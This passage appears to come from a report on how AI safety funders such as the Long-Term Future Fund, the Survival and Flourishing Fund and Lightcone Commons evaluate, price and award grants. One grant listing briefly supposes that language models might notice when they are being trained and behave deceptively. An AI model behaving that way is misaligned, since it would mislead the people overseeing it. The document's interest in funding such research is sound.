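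A member of the Manifold team used two invented sets of 100 projects to show how the importance of screening depends on the harm projects could do. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the other 95 achieve nothing. Funding all 100 produces a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. Funding everything produces a net loss of 1,000, so careful screening is much more important. The team member thought real projects were closer to the first set. Other funders had turned Manifold down when it looked unpromising, which may have influenced this view.

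It can be hard to judge whether funding a piece of safety research will do more good than harm. The LTFF gave $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their work on "activation addition" into academic papers. This technique steers a language model by adding numbers to its internal signals while it runs. The managers thought the research was good and that criticism from academics would make the field more rigorous. They also wanted to see whether outside writers could prepare such papers without taking up much of senior researchers' time. But making a model easier to steer also makes it a better product, which could attract investment and speed up the development of more powerful systems. Zhang wrote that he and his colleagues often found such cases difficult and were still learning how to decide them, but he guessed that this grant was right.

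A grant can also do harm by strengthening an organisation the managers have doubts about. Parikh recommended $72,827 for Conjecture, an AI safety company, to hold a two-day workshop with researchers in Japan. He liked the plan because hardly anyone had tried to interest Japanese researchers in AI safety. But he had concerns about the company's leadership and did not want to increase its influence. He also suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop itself, in which case the grant would free its own money for something less useful. He still recommended the grant, though he estimated that these considerations reduced its value per dollar by about three-quarters.

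Zhang and Parikh promised donors that the fund would never pay for a project it expected to do more harm than good, however much money it had. The published scoring rule offered weaker protection than that promise, because it averaged the managers' scores and mentioned no veto. For example, a project with hypothetical scores of 5, 5 and −1 would average 3 and pass the highest bar the fund used, even though one manager believed it was harmful. In practice, that manager could argue with the others before the vote, but only if they discussed the application. Zhang and colleagues report that when people asked the managers for assurance that the fund's work was not harmful overall, the managers could not give a strong one.

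### Outside advice and conflicts of interest

A small team can't understand every proposal it receives through an open call. Before recommending $17,000 for the anonymous biotechnology researcher, Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both were positive. Zhang thought the grant might be one of the fund's best in biosecurity that year, but said he had relied on his advisers more than he would have liked.

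Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who uses mathematical theories of learning to study AI alignment. He had read little of her central work, which is highly technical, and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on favourable references and on her comments in other discussions, which he thought showed a deep understanding of the problem. Bergal and colleagues published his reasons, including his warning that he did not much trust his predictions about the work's effects.

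References can come from people with a stake in the project. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, evaluated a request for $167,480 from four researchers who wanted to extend a method for detecting whether an AI system believes what it says. He doubted that the method would contribute much to solving alignment, and none of the four had an established research record. He became much more enthusiastic after receiving strong references, including one from Colin Burns, who led the paper that introduced the method. Burns was unusually well placed to judge the team's ability, but he also had an obvious interest in seeing people build on his work.

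The managers also had personal and professional ties to applicants. In early 2020, *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) set out a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the LTFF. It would supplement the Centre for Effective Altruism's general policy, which was narrower and mainly covered direct financial interests. Under a draft of the general rules, managers could not take part in decisions on grants to their own organisations, except to argue against them. If a colleague proposed such a grant, they could answer factual questions but not promote it.

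Friendships with applicants were harder to deal with. One participant in the discussion thought it obvious that managers should withdraw from decisions about close friends. A fund manager was unsure, and planned to disclose such friendships for a while and let donors say whether they thought any grants had suffered. The argument against strict recusal was that in a small field, the manager who knows an applicant personally may be the only one who can judge the work. If that manager doesn't vote but still describes the applicant to colleagues, the colleagues end up voting on how much they trust the description, and the record doesn't show who really made the decision.

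The fund therefore hesitated to exclude managers with conflicts of interest from decisions. When the only managers who strongly supported a project had a weak conflict, the fund looked for more references and other outside evidence but usually still counted their votes. Critics replied that it was the fund's job to find a stricter system that did not punish applicants for whom they knew. They also asked what would happen if several managers had to withdraw from the same decision.

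A 2021 grant shows how little recusal can change. Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent research on AI safety. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who had been working with Shimi, took no part in the final discussion or the vote. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, was usually wary of funding people to do research alone. He made an exception partly because Hubinger was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week.

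### Setting the stipend

Once the managers liked a project, they had to decide how much to pay. Many grants covered one person's living costs, with no employer's pay scale to follow. The principal investigator reviewed the applicant's budget, and the chair and the director of EA Funds then checked the amount. According to Parikh's appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues, managers commonly started from 70% of what they thought the applicant would earn for similar work in industry in the same place. They accepted requests close to that figure and considered changing those far from it, based on factors such as the applicant's track record.

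For a hypothetical applicant who could earn $150,000 a year in industry, the guideline gives $105,000 for a year, or $52,500 for six months. Managers would probably leave a six-month request for $50,000 unchanged but cut one for $75,000. They were less inclined to increase a low request, so applicants who did not know the guideline could lose money by asking for too little. Robert Miles asked for a $71,000 stipend in 2023–24, well below what he could have earned elsewhere. The fund paid that amount and counted the low cost in the grant's favour.

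The 30% discount was a compromise. Parikh wanted capable people to be able to leave industry without a huge sacrifice, but he also wanted to save money and discourage people attracted mainly by well-paid work with little supervision. Habryka thought self-employed people should receive 20–40% more to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. If managers also added this, pay would rise from 70% of an industry salary to between 84% and 98%.

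The managers disagreed about how closely to follow the guideline. Zhang says some disputes were about fairness between grantees or whether everyone should make an equal sacrifice, and others were about respecting normal pay in a field. For example, a doctoral student in machine learning might be able to earn a very high salary at a technology company, and paying 70% of it would give that student far more than others in the same laboratory receive.

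Gleave took a different approach in 2021, when he considered extra money for Sören Mindermann, a doctoral student at Oxford whose stipend was £15,000 a year. Gleave asked how much more work Mindermann could do with the money, for example by paying for better home equipment or a cleaner. He estimated that $20,000 a year would give a student like Mindermann between 2 and 8 more productive hours a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. For a typical junior researcher, he would have been very happy to pay $50 an hour, mildly in favour at $100 and inclined to refuse at $200. A strong or weak track record could change these limits by a factor of four.

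After FTX collapsed, Habryka began to wonder whether the fund should pay people much less. Lower stipends would help the field survive another sudden loss of money, but some talented researchers would take jobs in industry. He had not made up his mind when he recommended Turner's $220,000 grant.

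## Who is given the discretion: part-time experts, full-time staff, regrantors or an algorithm

The manager who led an LTFF evaluation decided whom to ask for advice, how much to trust it and what stipend to propose, so much depended on who the managers were. The LTFF chose people who worked in the field and evaluated grants part-time. Other funders rely on full-time staff, individual regrantors or an algorithm that combines several evaluators' rankings.

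### Part-time practitioners

LTFF managers generally spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to fund, such as technical research, policy or running an organisation. Caleb Parikh defended this choice in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, arguing that people who do the work can develop deep views about it, and that without such views it is hard to back promising ideas that are unfashionable or overlooked. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, an appeal to donors that one of the managers wrote in late 2024, adds that the team always had several people who knew AI safety well, usually including some who worked in it. Their knowledge was especially useful for assessing early-career independent researchers with few credentials.

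But people who are good at this work have little time to spare, which slowed decisions and changed how the managers worked together. When Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, the chair was an ordinary manager who also assigned applications. By 2023, as chair herself, she felt she was half-heartedly managing a small team whose members had little contact with one another. In her words, the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Managers who evaluate alone have fewer chances to catch one another's mistakes, and new managers have fewer chances to learn from colleagues.

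The fund also kept losing people who had learned the job. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan all became permanent managers after Bergal joined and had left by the time she announced she would step down. Bergal found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. By that rule, an application would take about four times as much of her time if its evaluator had six months' experience there rather than two years'.

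A former manager who commented on her announcement had a more basic objection. This manager had left because of duties on the board of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed, and decided not to return after becoming sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". The managers had a fair amount of power but little time, training or guidance. The commenter wanted the fund to recruit more widely and accept managers with less expertise if they had more time, but admitted never having done the hiring.

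Parikh estimates that the LTFF reached at least half of its applicants through the effective altruism community, but a fund can draw most of its applicants from one community and still judge them fairly. Showing that the managers favoured people they knew would require comparing the acceptance rates of acquaintances and strangers with equally good proposals.

The ARM Fund, where Parikh is managing director, kept the LTFF's model but narrowed the scope to risks from AI. It scores applications the same way and expected to set its funding bar between 2.5 and 3. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the managers look for a concrete account of how the work would make AI safer and a record of success, not necessarily in AI safety. They also ask how much more an applicant could do with extra money, since a researcher who uses $100,000 well might have no good use for several million.

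The managers sometimes fund a project partly to find out whether an approach works. While at the LTFF, the team made what it describes as the first grant to Robert Miles for videos explaining AI safety. At the time, other funders doubted the value of explaining technical work to the public outside academic papers and long blog posts. The team later counted the grant among its better ones and kept supporting Miles, whose videos reached hundreds of thousands of new people. Parikh expects well-informed practitioners to make bets like this, though the team itself judged this one a success.

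### Full-time staff

EA Funds had its Animal Welfare Fund in mind as a precedent when it chose full-time staff for the Transformative AI Fund. The Animal Welfare Fund had recently raised a lot of money and adopted a more ambitious strategy, which EA Funds believed was mainly because Karolina Sarek took on a full-time role there and hired a strong team.

Lowe Lundin heads the new fund. He previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation, co-founded a training organisation called Impact Academy and worked on AI in venture capital. When the fund launched in August 2026, EA Funds was looking for one full-time programme officer to work alongside him, someone who took the initiative and knew the field well enough to have independent views. The officer would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. Loïc Watine, who came from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, directs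 EA Funds. Parikh advises the new fund.

This team may have no more hours for evaluation than the LTFF did. If Lundin and the programme officer each spend 80% of a 40-hour week on grants, they will have about 3,300 hours a year, against roughly 3,100 at the LTFF in 2023 on Oliver Habryka's estimate. Lundin also has to raise money, which will reduce the time he can spend on grants. Full-time staff do have the advantages that evaluation is their main job, someone manages them, and they are at work when an urgent application arrives. The former LTFF manager thought people with more time and support would also make better decisions.

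The fund takes open applications and focuses on small grants, as the LTFF did. EA Funds did not expect it to make any grant above about $1 million in the foreseeable future, because larger funders already serve established organisations. The fund's seed money would pay for about 23 grants of the LTFF's average size. Two full-time evaluators would soon give that away, and EA Funds hoped to raise several times more.

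Parikh accepted that full-time staff help process many small applications and work with the people who handle payments, but he doubted that full-time grantmaking produces the best judgement. He argued that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the practical difficulties of research or of building an organisation, and rarely develop deep views of any area unless they bring years of experience. They can also find it hard to change direction, because they have made commitments to the community and have to seek out new information deliberately. He thought that giving away billions of dollars well would require more people who notice neglected considerations and act on them, and that a shortage of evaluators' hours was not the largest obstacle.

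EA Funds thinks grantmakers learn from the job. Someone who reads thousands of applications and follows the results can compare projects, see gaps in the field and warn new grantees about common mistakes. Neither side has shown which kind of knowledge leads to better grants, and the answer may depend on the application. Someone who does alignment research is better placed to spot a mistaken research plan. But Lundin's experience of founding an organisation and working in venture capital may be just as useful for judging new organisations, which the Transformative AI Fund most wants to support.

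The LTFF's later team mixed part-time managers with Parikh and Linchuan Zhang, who worked for EA Funds full-time, so the fund's history doesn't settle the argument either.

Full-time staff also answer to an employer, which affects what they can fund. Parikh wrote that many of the LTFF grants he found most exciting created legal or reputational risks for CEA, such as grants to companies or for work close to political advocacy. Over time he began to consider only grants that CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA to make, but he no longer wanted to make it himself. CEA is also the parent organisation of the Transformative AI Fund, although Parikh understood that EA Funds and CEA were trying to make such grants easier.

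### Regrantors

A regrantor can fund a project that nobody else likes, whereas even an enthusiastic LTFF manager needed some support from colleagues. Regranting suits small or urgent projects, especially when the regrantor knows the applicant and would learn little more from a long evaluation.

On Manifund, applicants post their proposals in public, and regrantors or other donors decide whether to fund them. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* identifies two problems with this. No regrantor or donor has to evaluate any given project, so a good proposal can go unanswered. Applicants also cannot explain sensitive circumstances in confidence. The biotechnology researcher whom the LTFF funded anonymously, for instance, could not have applied on Manifund without giving up anonymity. The criticism comes from a manager who was raising money for a rival funder, but both problems follow from the way the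 site works.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has combined regranting with a slower evaluation process, giving "speculation grantors" budgets they can spend before its evaluators finish a round. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports that evaluators recommended $19.01 million that year, of which $3.99 million, or 21%, had already gone out as speculation grants. The speculation grantors had also paid out $0.85 million beyond what the evaluators recommended.

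At Lightcone Commons, grantors receive refunds when the next round supports projects they funded, which also serves as a test of their judgement. Habryka encourages funders to also refund part of the cost when a project narrowly fails, and to give more to grantors whose choices later look very good.

Suppose a grantor has $100,000 and makes five grants of $20,000. Three of the projects receive at least $20,000 each in the next round, so the grantor gets $60,000 back. A funder refunds half of the grant to a fourth project that nearly succeeded, which adds $10,000, and the grantor gets nothing back for the fifth. The grantor now has $70,000 for the next quarter. If the evaluators had supported all five projects, the grantor would have had $100,000 again.

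This gives a careless grantor less and less to spend. But it also rewards grantors for guessing what the evaluators will like, and one of the main reasons to have regrantors is that they can support projects a committee would miss. Funders can correct for this by topping up the budget of a grantor who disagreed with the evaluators and turned out to be right, but it may take years to find out who was right.

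The grantors on Lightcone Commons can also work with very little supervision. A funder can review each grant personally, ask the platform's staff to go through a checklist, or let payments go out as soon as possible without review. On 23 November, Nathan Young wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange's founders, gave budgets to many regrantors. Young set aside the fraud at FTX and asked which grants had done the most harm and how Lightcone Commons could avoid repeating the mistakes. His post gives an impression of the current mood but doesn't count the bad grants from either period.

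In the discussion that followed, Young said he wanted the field to have a better way to report misconduct, but he could not see how to build one without making people afraid to speak or act. Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for AI safety software projects, suggested an "AI safety court" that would settle allegations for several organisations at once. A regrantor needs something like this more than a committee does, because a person deciding alone may never meet a colleague who knows about an applicant's past behaviour. When several managers score the same application, one of them may already have heard about it.

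### The S-Process

The S-Process splits the discretion between evaluators, who judge projects, and funders, who judge the evaluators. The people who run the Survival and Flourishing Fund developed it with Habryka's team, and it has distributed more than $100 million through that fund and Lightspeed Grants.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for a project. For example, the first $50,000 might pay for a researcher the project badly needs, and the next $50,000 for a slightly better office. Software uses these estimates to simulate how the money would be divided. The evaluators then vote on which disagreements to discuss, and they can change their estimates until the end of the last meeting. Funders specify how much they value letting each evaluator direct another dollar, and they can adjust this as they learn more about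 the evaluators.

Lightcone Commons asks for the same information in the form of a "funding order". An evaluator gives money to the best project until another dollar would do no more good there than at the second-best, then funds both until a dollar to a third would do as much good, and so on. A funder can make such an order for projects, evaluators or a mix of the two. For example, a funder who trusts Alice most can put her first until her remaining recommendations are only as good as Bob's.

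When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose A is giving away $3 million and B $1 million. A wants a research group to receive up to $100,000, and B wants it to receive up to $150,000.

| Part of the grant | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000 | nothing | $50,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $75,000 |

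A has three times B's budget and pays three-quarters of the part they both want. B pays for the rest alone, so in this case they contribute equally. Evaluators share costs by the same rule, based on the money funders have assigned to each.

The rule reduces but doesn't remove the temptation to let others give first. According to the Lightcone Commons website, every donor to a non-profit would prefer to go last, because other people's money leaves more for the causes that only that donor cares about. If A left the research group out of its funding order, B would pay the whole $150,000 and A would have $75,000 more to spend elsewhere. Whenever one funder changes a budget or an order, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve their final grants. B could therefore refuse to cover the whole cost, but couldn't know whether A had honestly changed its mind. The website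 describes the method only as "good enough".

Evaluators do not know in advance how much money funders will assign to them, so they rank more projects than they expect to fund. This lets funders increase their giving late in the process without asking for new evaluations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used this flexibility repeatedly, as its 2024 announcement and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) show. An earlier round, which included $9.62 million of grants recommended by Lightspeed Grants, also slightly exceeded its estimate.

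| Survival and Flourishing Fund round | Estimate beforehand | Total announced |
|---|---|---|
| Round that included Lightspeed Grants | $9–21 million | $21.29 million |
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.33 million |

A part-time committee that had evaluated only enough projects to spend $20 million would have struggled to find good uses for another $14 million at the end. But the S-Process evaluators are also short of time, and Zvi found that he had to rely on rules of thumb. The process turns each hurried opinion into an exact sum of money, so the result can look more precise than the opinions behind it.

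The algorithm also contains choices about what to value. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund boosted the evaluations of applicants who agreed to receive part of their money as a pledge to match other people's donations. The fund hoped this would make grantees less dependent on its own funders. Habryka removed this special treatment from Lightcone Commons and let each evaluator decide whether a matching pledge makes a grant more worthwhile.

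The choice of evaluators probably affects the outcome more than any formula. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints separate groups of evaluators for different goals. According to Shapira, its 2026 round had six for the main track, three for a "freedom" track on avoiding concentrations of power, and three for a "fairness" track on using AI to help people with little power. The fund created that year's theme rounds partly to reach work that earlier rounds may not have supported, which suggests that its usual evaluators may not have been finding all the kinds of work it wanted.

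### Lightcone Commons and its first round

Lightcone Commons lets an evaluator support an unpopular project without persuading the other evaluators. Alignment Ecosystem Development, for example, divided the LTFF's managers. Under Lightcone Commons, a single evaluator who ranked it first could have funded it with whatever money funders had assigned to that evaluator.

The same freedom applies to projects that other people consider dangerous. Habryka gave funders and evaluators no way to block one another's grants, because he wanted people with very different views to share costs where they agree. The platform's charity and company can refuse to handle a payment, and the law sometimes requires them to, but a funder can still pay the grantee directly. Opponents can publish their objections on the platform, but the funder is free to ignore them.

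The tentative pledges that Habryka listed for the first round add up to about $24.3 million, near the top of the range he had planned for:

- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype's early engineering team and the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pledged $10 million if others gave at least as much.
- Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, pledged about $5 million.
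- Two anonymous donors pledged at least $3 million and $2 million.
- The LTFF and the ARM Fund pledged about $2 million each.
- Two smaller donors pledged about $300,000 between them.

Funders could change these amounts or withdraw until the round ended, so the final total may differ. By 14 November 2026, Lightcone Commons had published a report on what the round funded.

Tallinn would provide about 41% of the money under these pledges. Shapira describes him as one of the largest shareholders in Anthropic, a leading AI company. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* warned that investments like this give many funders of AI safety a real or apparent conflict of interest, since some of the work they support should be free to criticise the companies. The S-Process helps by putting independent evaluators between the funder and the grantee, but the funder still chooses which evaluators to follow and can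 ignore all of them.

Seven evaluators had agreed to take part when the platform opened. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead MIRI, which received some of the LTFF's largest early grants, and Habryka and Parikh were LTFF managers. The other three were Zvi, the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. So four of the seven came from two organisations whose members have worked alongside one another for years. Habryka selects the evaluators himself, unless a funder brings one. The complaint that LTFF money moved within existing social circles could easily apply here too. A commenter on the announcement of the LTFF's closure predicted that many recipients of its remaining money through the platform would be friends or former colleagues of those giving it, but thought this was inevitable in a small field and acceptable as long as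 everyone recognised it.

Evaluators who work in the field may also run organisations that need donations. Zvi supported Lightcone Commons and announced in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he would evaluate grants for it. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), published that December, he appealed for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group he helps with advice and fundraising. Such an evaluator has to judge other people's projects while hoping that some of the same donors will support his own.

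The platform pays its evaluators 2% of the money they direct and keeps 3% for itself, with lower rates for the largest funders. At the 2% rate, someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. New evaluators should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 each quarter. The fee helps attract capable people who could earn more elsewhere, but it depends on how much funders trust an evaluator, not directly on how the grants turn out. Funders may eventually stop following someone whose recommendations disappoint them, but until then an evaluator can earn more by writing persuasively and arguing well in the debates that the platform records for funders.

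An applicant to Lightcone Commons cannot count on an evaluator reading the proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators to look at least briefly at every application in the round, and it has usually assigned each one to somebody for a closer look. Habryka dropped both requirements so that evaluators could concentrate on subjects they understand. Lightcone Commons staff read every application first, give each one several ratings from one to five stars, and add tags and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. A busy evaluator may well start with the applications that have the most stars. The staff would then have considerable influence over which applicants unknown to the evaluators are considered, even though no funder has chosen to follow the staff's judgment.

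## Whom and what open funds pay for

Most of the people the LTFF paid would not have appeared on a list of charities. Many had no employer, and some needed money for only a few weeks' work or a single purchase. Bergal and colleagues listed 261 public grants from January 2022 to April 2023, each with a one-line description. The smallest grant for work on AI was $745, to help one person take part in a training programme. The largest was $401,537, for salaries and overheads at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group.

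### People and projects without a charity behind them

Researchers without an employer often asked for living costs. Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 for 18 months of independent study and research on corrigibility, the problem of building AI that lets people correct it. An anonymous grantee received $110,000 for one year of study in AI alignment, about five and a half times as much per month. The managers' guideline on industry pay may explain much of the gap.

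Other grantees were changing field. Brian Porter received $60,000 to spend a year moving from academic philosophy to alignment research. Adam Shimi received $60,000 in 2021 to help him move from theoretical computer science, according to the Long-Term Future Fund (2021). Grants for a first attempt could be much smaller. One mathematician received $5,300 to study machine learning for three months, and planned to reproduce a published paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer.

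Seven of the listed grants went to people continuing work they had begun in SERI MATS, an eight-week mentoring programme. These grants totalled about $461,000, more than the $316,000 the LTFF gave the programme itself in June 2022.

Some grants went to new organisations. Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, which hoped to build interpretability tools that would work on any kind of AI model. Matthew Gray, the fund manager who evaluated the application, was impressed by her research at SERI MATS, where she had helped discover fragments of text that make language models behave strangely. The fund also approved $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to set up Palisade Research, which planned to demonstrate how AI could help hackers and to explain such risks to governments and the public.

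Many of the other grants paid for things researchers or the public could use. Logan Smith received $40,000 to build language-model tools that would give researchers feedback, and Max Räuker received $15,000, partly to maintain a site for sharing documents on AI governance. Jérémy Perret received $24,800 for outreach in France about AI alignment, through video, audio, writing and events. The fund paid $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off, and $3,000 to keep a copy of a collection of alignment research in an Arctic archive for five years.

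### What the public list contains

EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants that the organisation's four funds made between 2017 and 2025. It can be filtered by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by subject, so counting the AI safety grants requires reading the descriptions and deciding which ones qualify.

Of the 261 grants in Bergal and colleagues' list, 194 were mainly for work on AI, judging by their descriptions. These grants total about $7.8 million of the $10.0 million listed. Most of the other 67 went to work on pandemics, forecasting, the effective altruism and rationality communities, or subjects their descriptions do not specify. The table sorts the 194 AI grants by main purpose.

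| Main purpose | Grants in 2022 | Grants in January–April 2023 | Total value | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research by individuals and small teams | 65 | 27 | $3.69 million | $25,000 |
| Study, degrees and career changes | 42 | 20 | $1.42 million | $12,000 |
| Training programmes, events and community groups | 16 | 4 | $1.26 million | $41,000 |
| Tools, communication and support for researchers | 8 | 7 | $0.52 million | $24,000 |
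| Setting up or staffing an organisation | 3 | 2 | $0.89 million | $195,000 |

Many stipends covered both research and study. The table lists these as study if the description mentions learning new skills, a degree or a change of career. Another reader might move a dozen grants between the first two rows, but together those rows would still contain about four-fifths of the AI grants.

The list also leaves out 52 grantees who received $1.41 million in total and asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. The Palisade grant is missing too, even though the same report describes it. The fund had approved but not yet paid a few of the listed grants.

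Nearly a third of the AI grants (61) were for less than $10,000, which was the LTFF's minimum grant before 2021. Together they totaled about $292,000, less than the single grant to SERI MATS. The 21 grants of $100,000 or more made up 45% of the money. Many of the managers' decisions therefore hardly affected the budget, but someone still had to read each application and arrange each payment.

The average grant shrank as the number of grants grew. The 27 grants that EA Funds reported in May 2021 averaged about $61,100. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported 34 grantees and an average of $61,200 for the second half of that year. The average was about $34,600 in the year to March 2023, and about $38,000 for the 141 grants that Zhang and colleagues counted between May 2023 and March 2024. The fund had already lowered its minimum grant by the second half of 2021, so that change alone cannot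 explain the fall. More people seeking small grants had probably heard of the fund by the time the average fell.

Averages hide how small a typical grant was. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which uses funders' own grant databases and covers the years up to 2024, gives the following figures for AI safety grants:

| Funder | Median grant | Average grant |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF | $25,000 | not given |
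| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | $274,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $257,000 | $1.67 million |

The LTFF's median grant was $25,000, close to the $21,000 median of the 194 grants above. Open Philanthropy's median was $257,000, about ten times the LTFF's. One LTFF manager used $100,000 a year as a typical stipend. At that rate, $25,000 supports one researcher for three months, and $257,000 supports a team of two or three for a year.

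### What four grantees asked for

Joshua Clymer, who had worked on building up and explaining the field of AI safety, asked for $1,500 to rent powerful computer chips for his first technical project. He wanted to test whether a language model that has learned to follow instructions in one setting will also follow them in very different ones. He planned to train a model on data from a non-expert who could not judge its answers properly, then have an expert assess the results. If people are to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, those systems must behave well even where their trainers could not check them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers liked the project because it was cheap and practical and addressed an obvious difficulty.

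An academic could have paid for such an experiment from a laboratory budget. Someone without one may struggle to find even $1,500, and few foundations would consider a grant that small.

David Krueger's $200,000 went towards a laboratory budget for computing and researchers' stipends at a new University of Cambridge group working on deep learning and AI alignment. The ARM Fund's *Grants* page classes it as "building research capacity", together with the money for SERI MATS. Neither that page nor the fund's 2023 donation appeal explains why the managers approved it. Later, in November 2022, the LTFF paid Alan Chan $12,321 to visit Krueger and study language models, and by 2023 one of Krueger's doctoral students, Lauro Langosco, was a guest manager at the fund.

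Daniel Filan asked for $23,544, or $1,962 an episode, to make 12 more episodes of AXRP, a podcast in which he interviews researchers about reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The sum covered his time, hosting, editing and transcription. Asya Bergal, who had recommended an earlier grant to the podcast, had listened to or read several episodes and thought he asked good questions. She often understood research better from talks than from papers. In conversation, researchers also explain why they chose a problem and how confident they are in their conclusions, which they may leave out of published work. Filan supplied survey results comparing AXRP with other resources, but Bergal did not study them closely because she was already inclined to fund it.

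Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to pay outside writers to help turn their team's posts on activation addition into academic papers. The grant was partly a test of whether this could save senior researchers' time. The team had already done most of the research and posted the main results on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. One post examined a neural network that solves mazes, and another showed how to steer an older language model, GPT-2 XL. FAR AI, a research organisation, administered the money.

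### Applications near the funding bar

The fund selected these grants to show to donors. Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they highlight, including Clymer's and the one for activation addition, are probably unrepresentative of the average grant and certainly of the marginal one. A list of nine applications that the Long-Term Future Fund published in November 2024 is a better guide to what an extra donation would buy. The managers fictionalised the details to protect applicants, but based the list on projects they had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months.

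Seven of the nine concern AI:

- $60,000 for six months of independent research on whether language models can tell when they are in training or in use, and might behave deceptively as a result.
- $65,000 for three people to spend three months building a test of how far language models pursue goals.
- $6,000 for an engineer with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with short, readable programs.
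- $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on predicting how AI systems will behave.
- $25,000 for an expert in international law to finish a book on governing catastrophic risks from AI.
- $40,000 for an eight-month study of how companies and others form alliances over AI policy.
- $50,000 for a year of running an AI safety community in Southeast Asia that had grown from 20 members to more than 250.

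The other two, for $105,000 and $40,000, concern the security of biotechnology.

The weaknesses of these proposals are hard to see. Most of the researchers have publications, several in leading journals or conferences, and the Southeast Asian group can show that it has attracted people. The descriptions also read like good applications and leave out the managers' doubts, so a donor cannot tell from them whether a project fell short because its plan was vague, its references were lukewarm or its cost was too high.

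The fund did not say which of the nine it had accepted, either. The introduction says the list includes both accepted and rejected projects, while the closing note describes them as "at or just below" the funding bar, which suggests most were rejected. One reader said they missed the verdicts and asked whether applicants could have been accepted by requesting 10–25% less. The question matters especially for larger requests, because a committee that considers value for money might approve one year of a doctorate but not three.

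The nine requests have a median of $50,000, twice the fund's usual grant, perhaps because the managers chose cases they thought would interest donors. An earlier list of promising projects that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly turned down includes a smaller request, for $25,000 to continue research on a language model that plays chess, partly to make its behaviour less aggressive.

### How the mix changed

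When SERI MATS began, junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research. Many had to find a mentor informally, sometimes by writing to strangers or at a conference. In Bergal and colleagues' report, Caleb Parikh said the programme had grown from seven mentors to 15 since the LTFF first supported it, and generally had many more qualified applicants than places. The fund was also helping to create applicants for its own grants. By late 2024, usually more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to the LTFF, according to *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*.

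Training had also become easier to find elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, a charity that runs courses on AI safety and pandemics, taught people the basics. Companies, universities and governments had become more willing to hire junior researchers and train them on the job. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written by an LTFF manager, welcomed this and said that over the previous one or two years the fund had made fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers. It was supporting more people who had successful careers in other fields or enough training to do useful research immediately.

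The manager gave no figures for this change. In the public list, study and career changes made up 31% of the AI grants in 2022 and 33% in the first four months of 2023, so any decline must have come later. The near-the-bar cases from November 2024 fit the manager's account. Nearly all of the fictionalised applicants already had a record of research or leadership, while Zhang's typical applicant in August 2023 was a student or recent graduate. But all these cases are illustrations, and the funding bar changed between the two dates.

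The LTFF's managers raised their bar for projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, part by part, how a neural network computes its answers. They did this because LTFF grantees had helped make the field a success, and by 2024 other funders and employers were putting much more money into it. The managers hoped some applicants would choose less crowded areas. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate and said the managers were still broadly optimistic about the work.

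This shows that an open call may not be equally open to every subject. Applicants could still propose whatever they liked, but an interpretability project now had a lower chance of funding than an equally good project on a more neglected subject. The fund was steering people towards neglected subjects, as a targeted call does, but it did this by making some grants harder to get and letting applicants choose what to propose instead.

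Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that by 2026 other grantmakers had set up programmes making many grants for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 survey of funders, puts the LTFF at about $3 million, behind BlueDot Impact at $4 million and Manifund at $6 million.

The smallest grants may be the hardest to replace. EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund's grants typically start at $10,000. The fund does not rule out smaller grants, but Clymer's $1,500 grant and nearly a third of the LTFF's AI grants in 2022 and early 2023 were below that amount.

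### Does a stipend keep people in insecure work?

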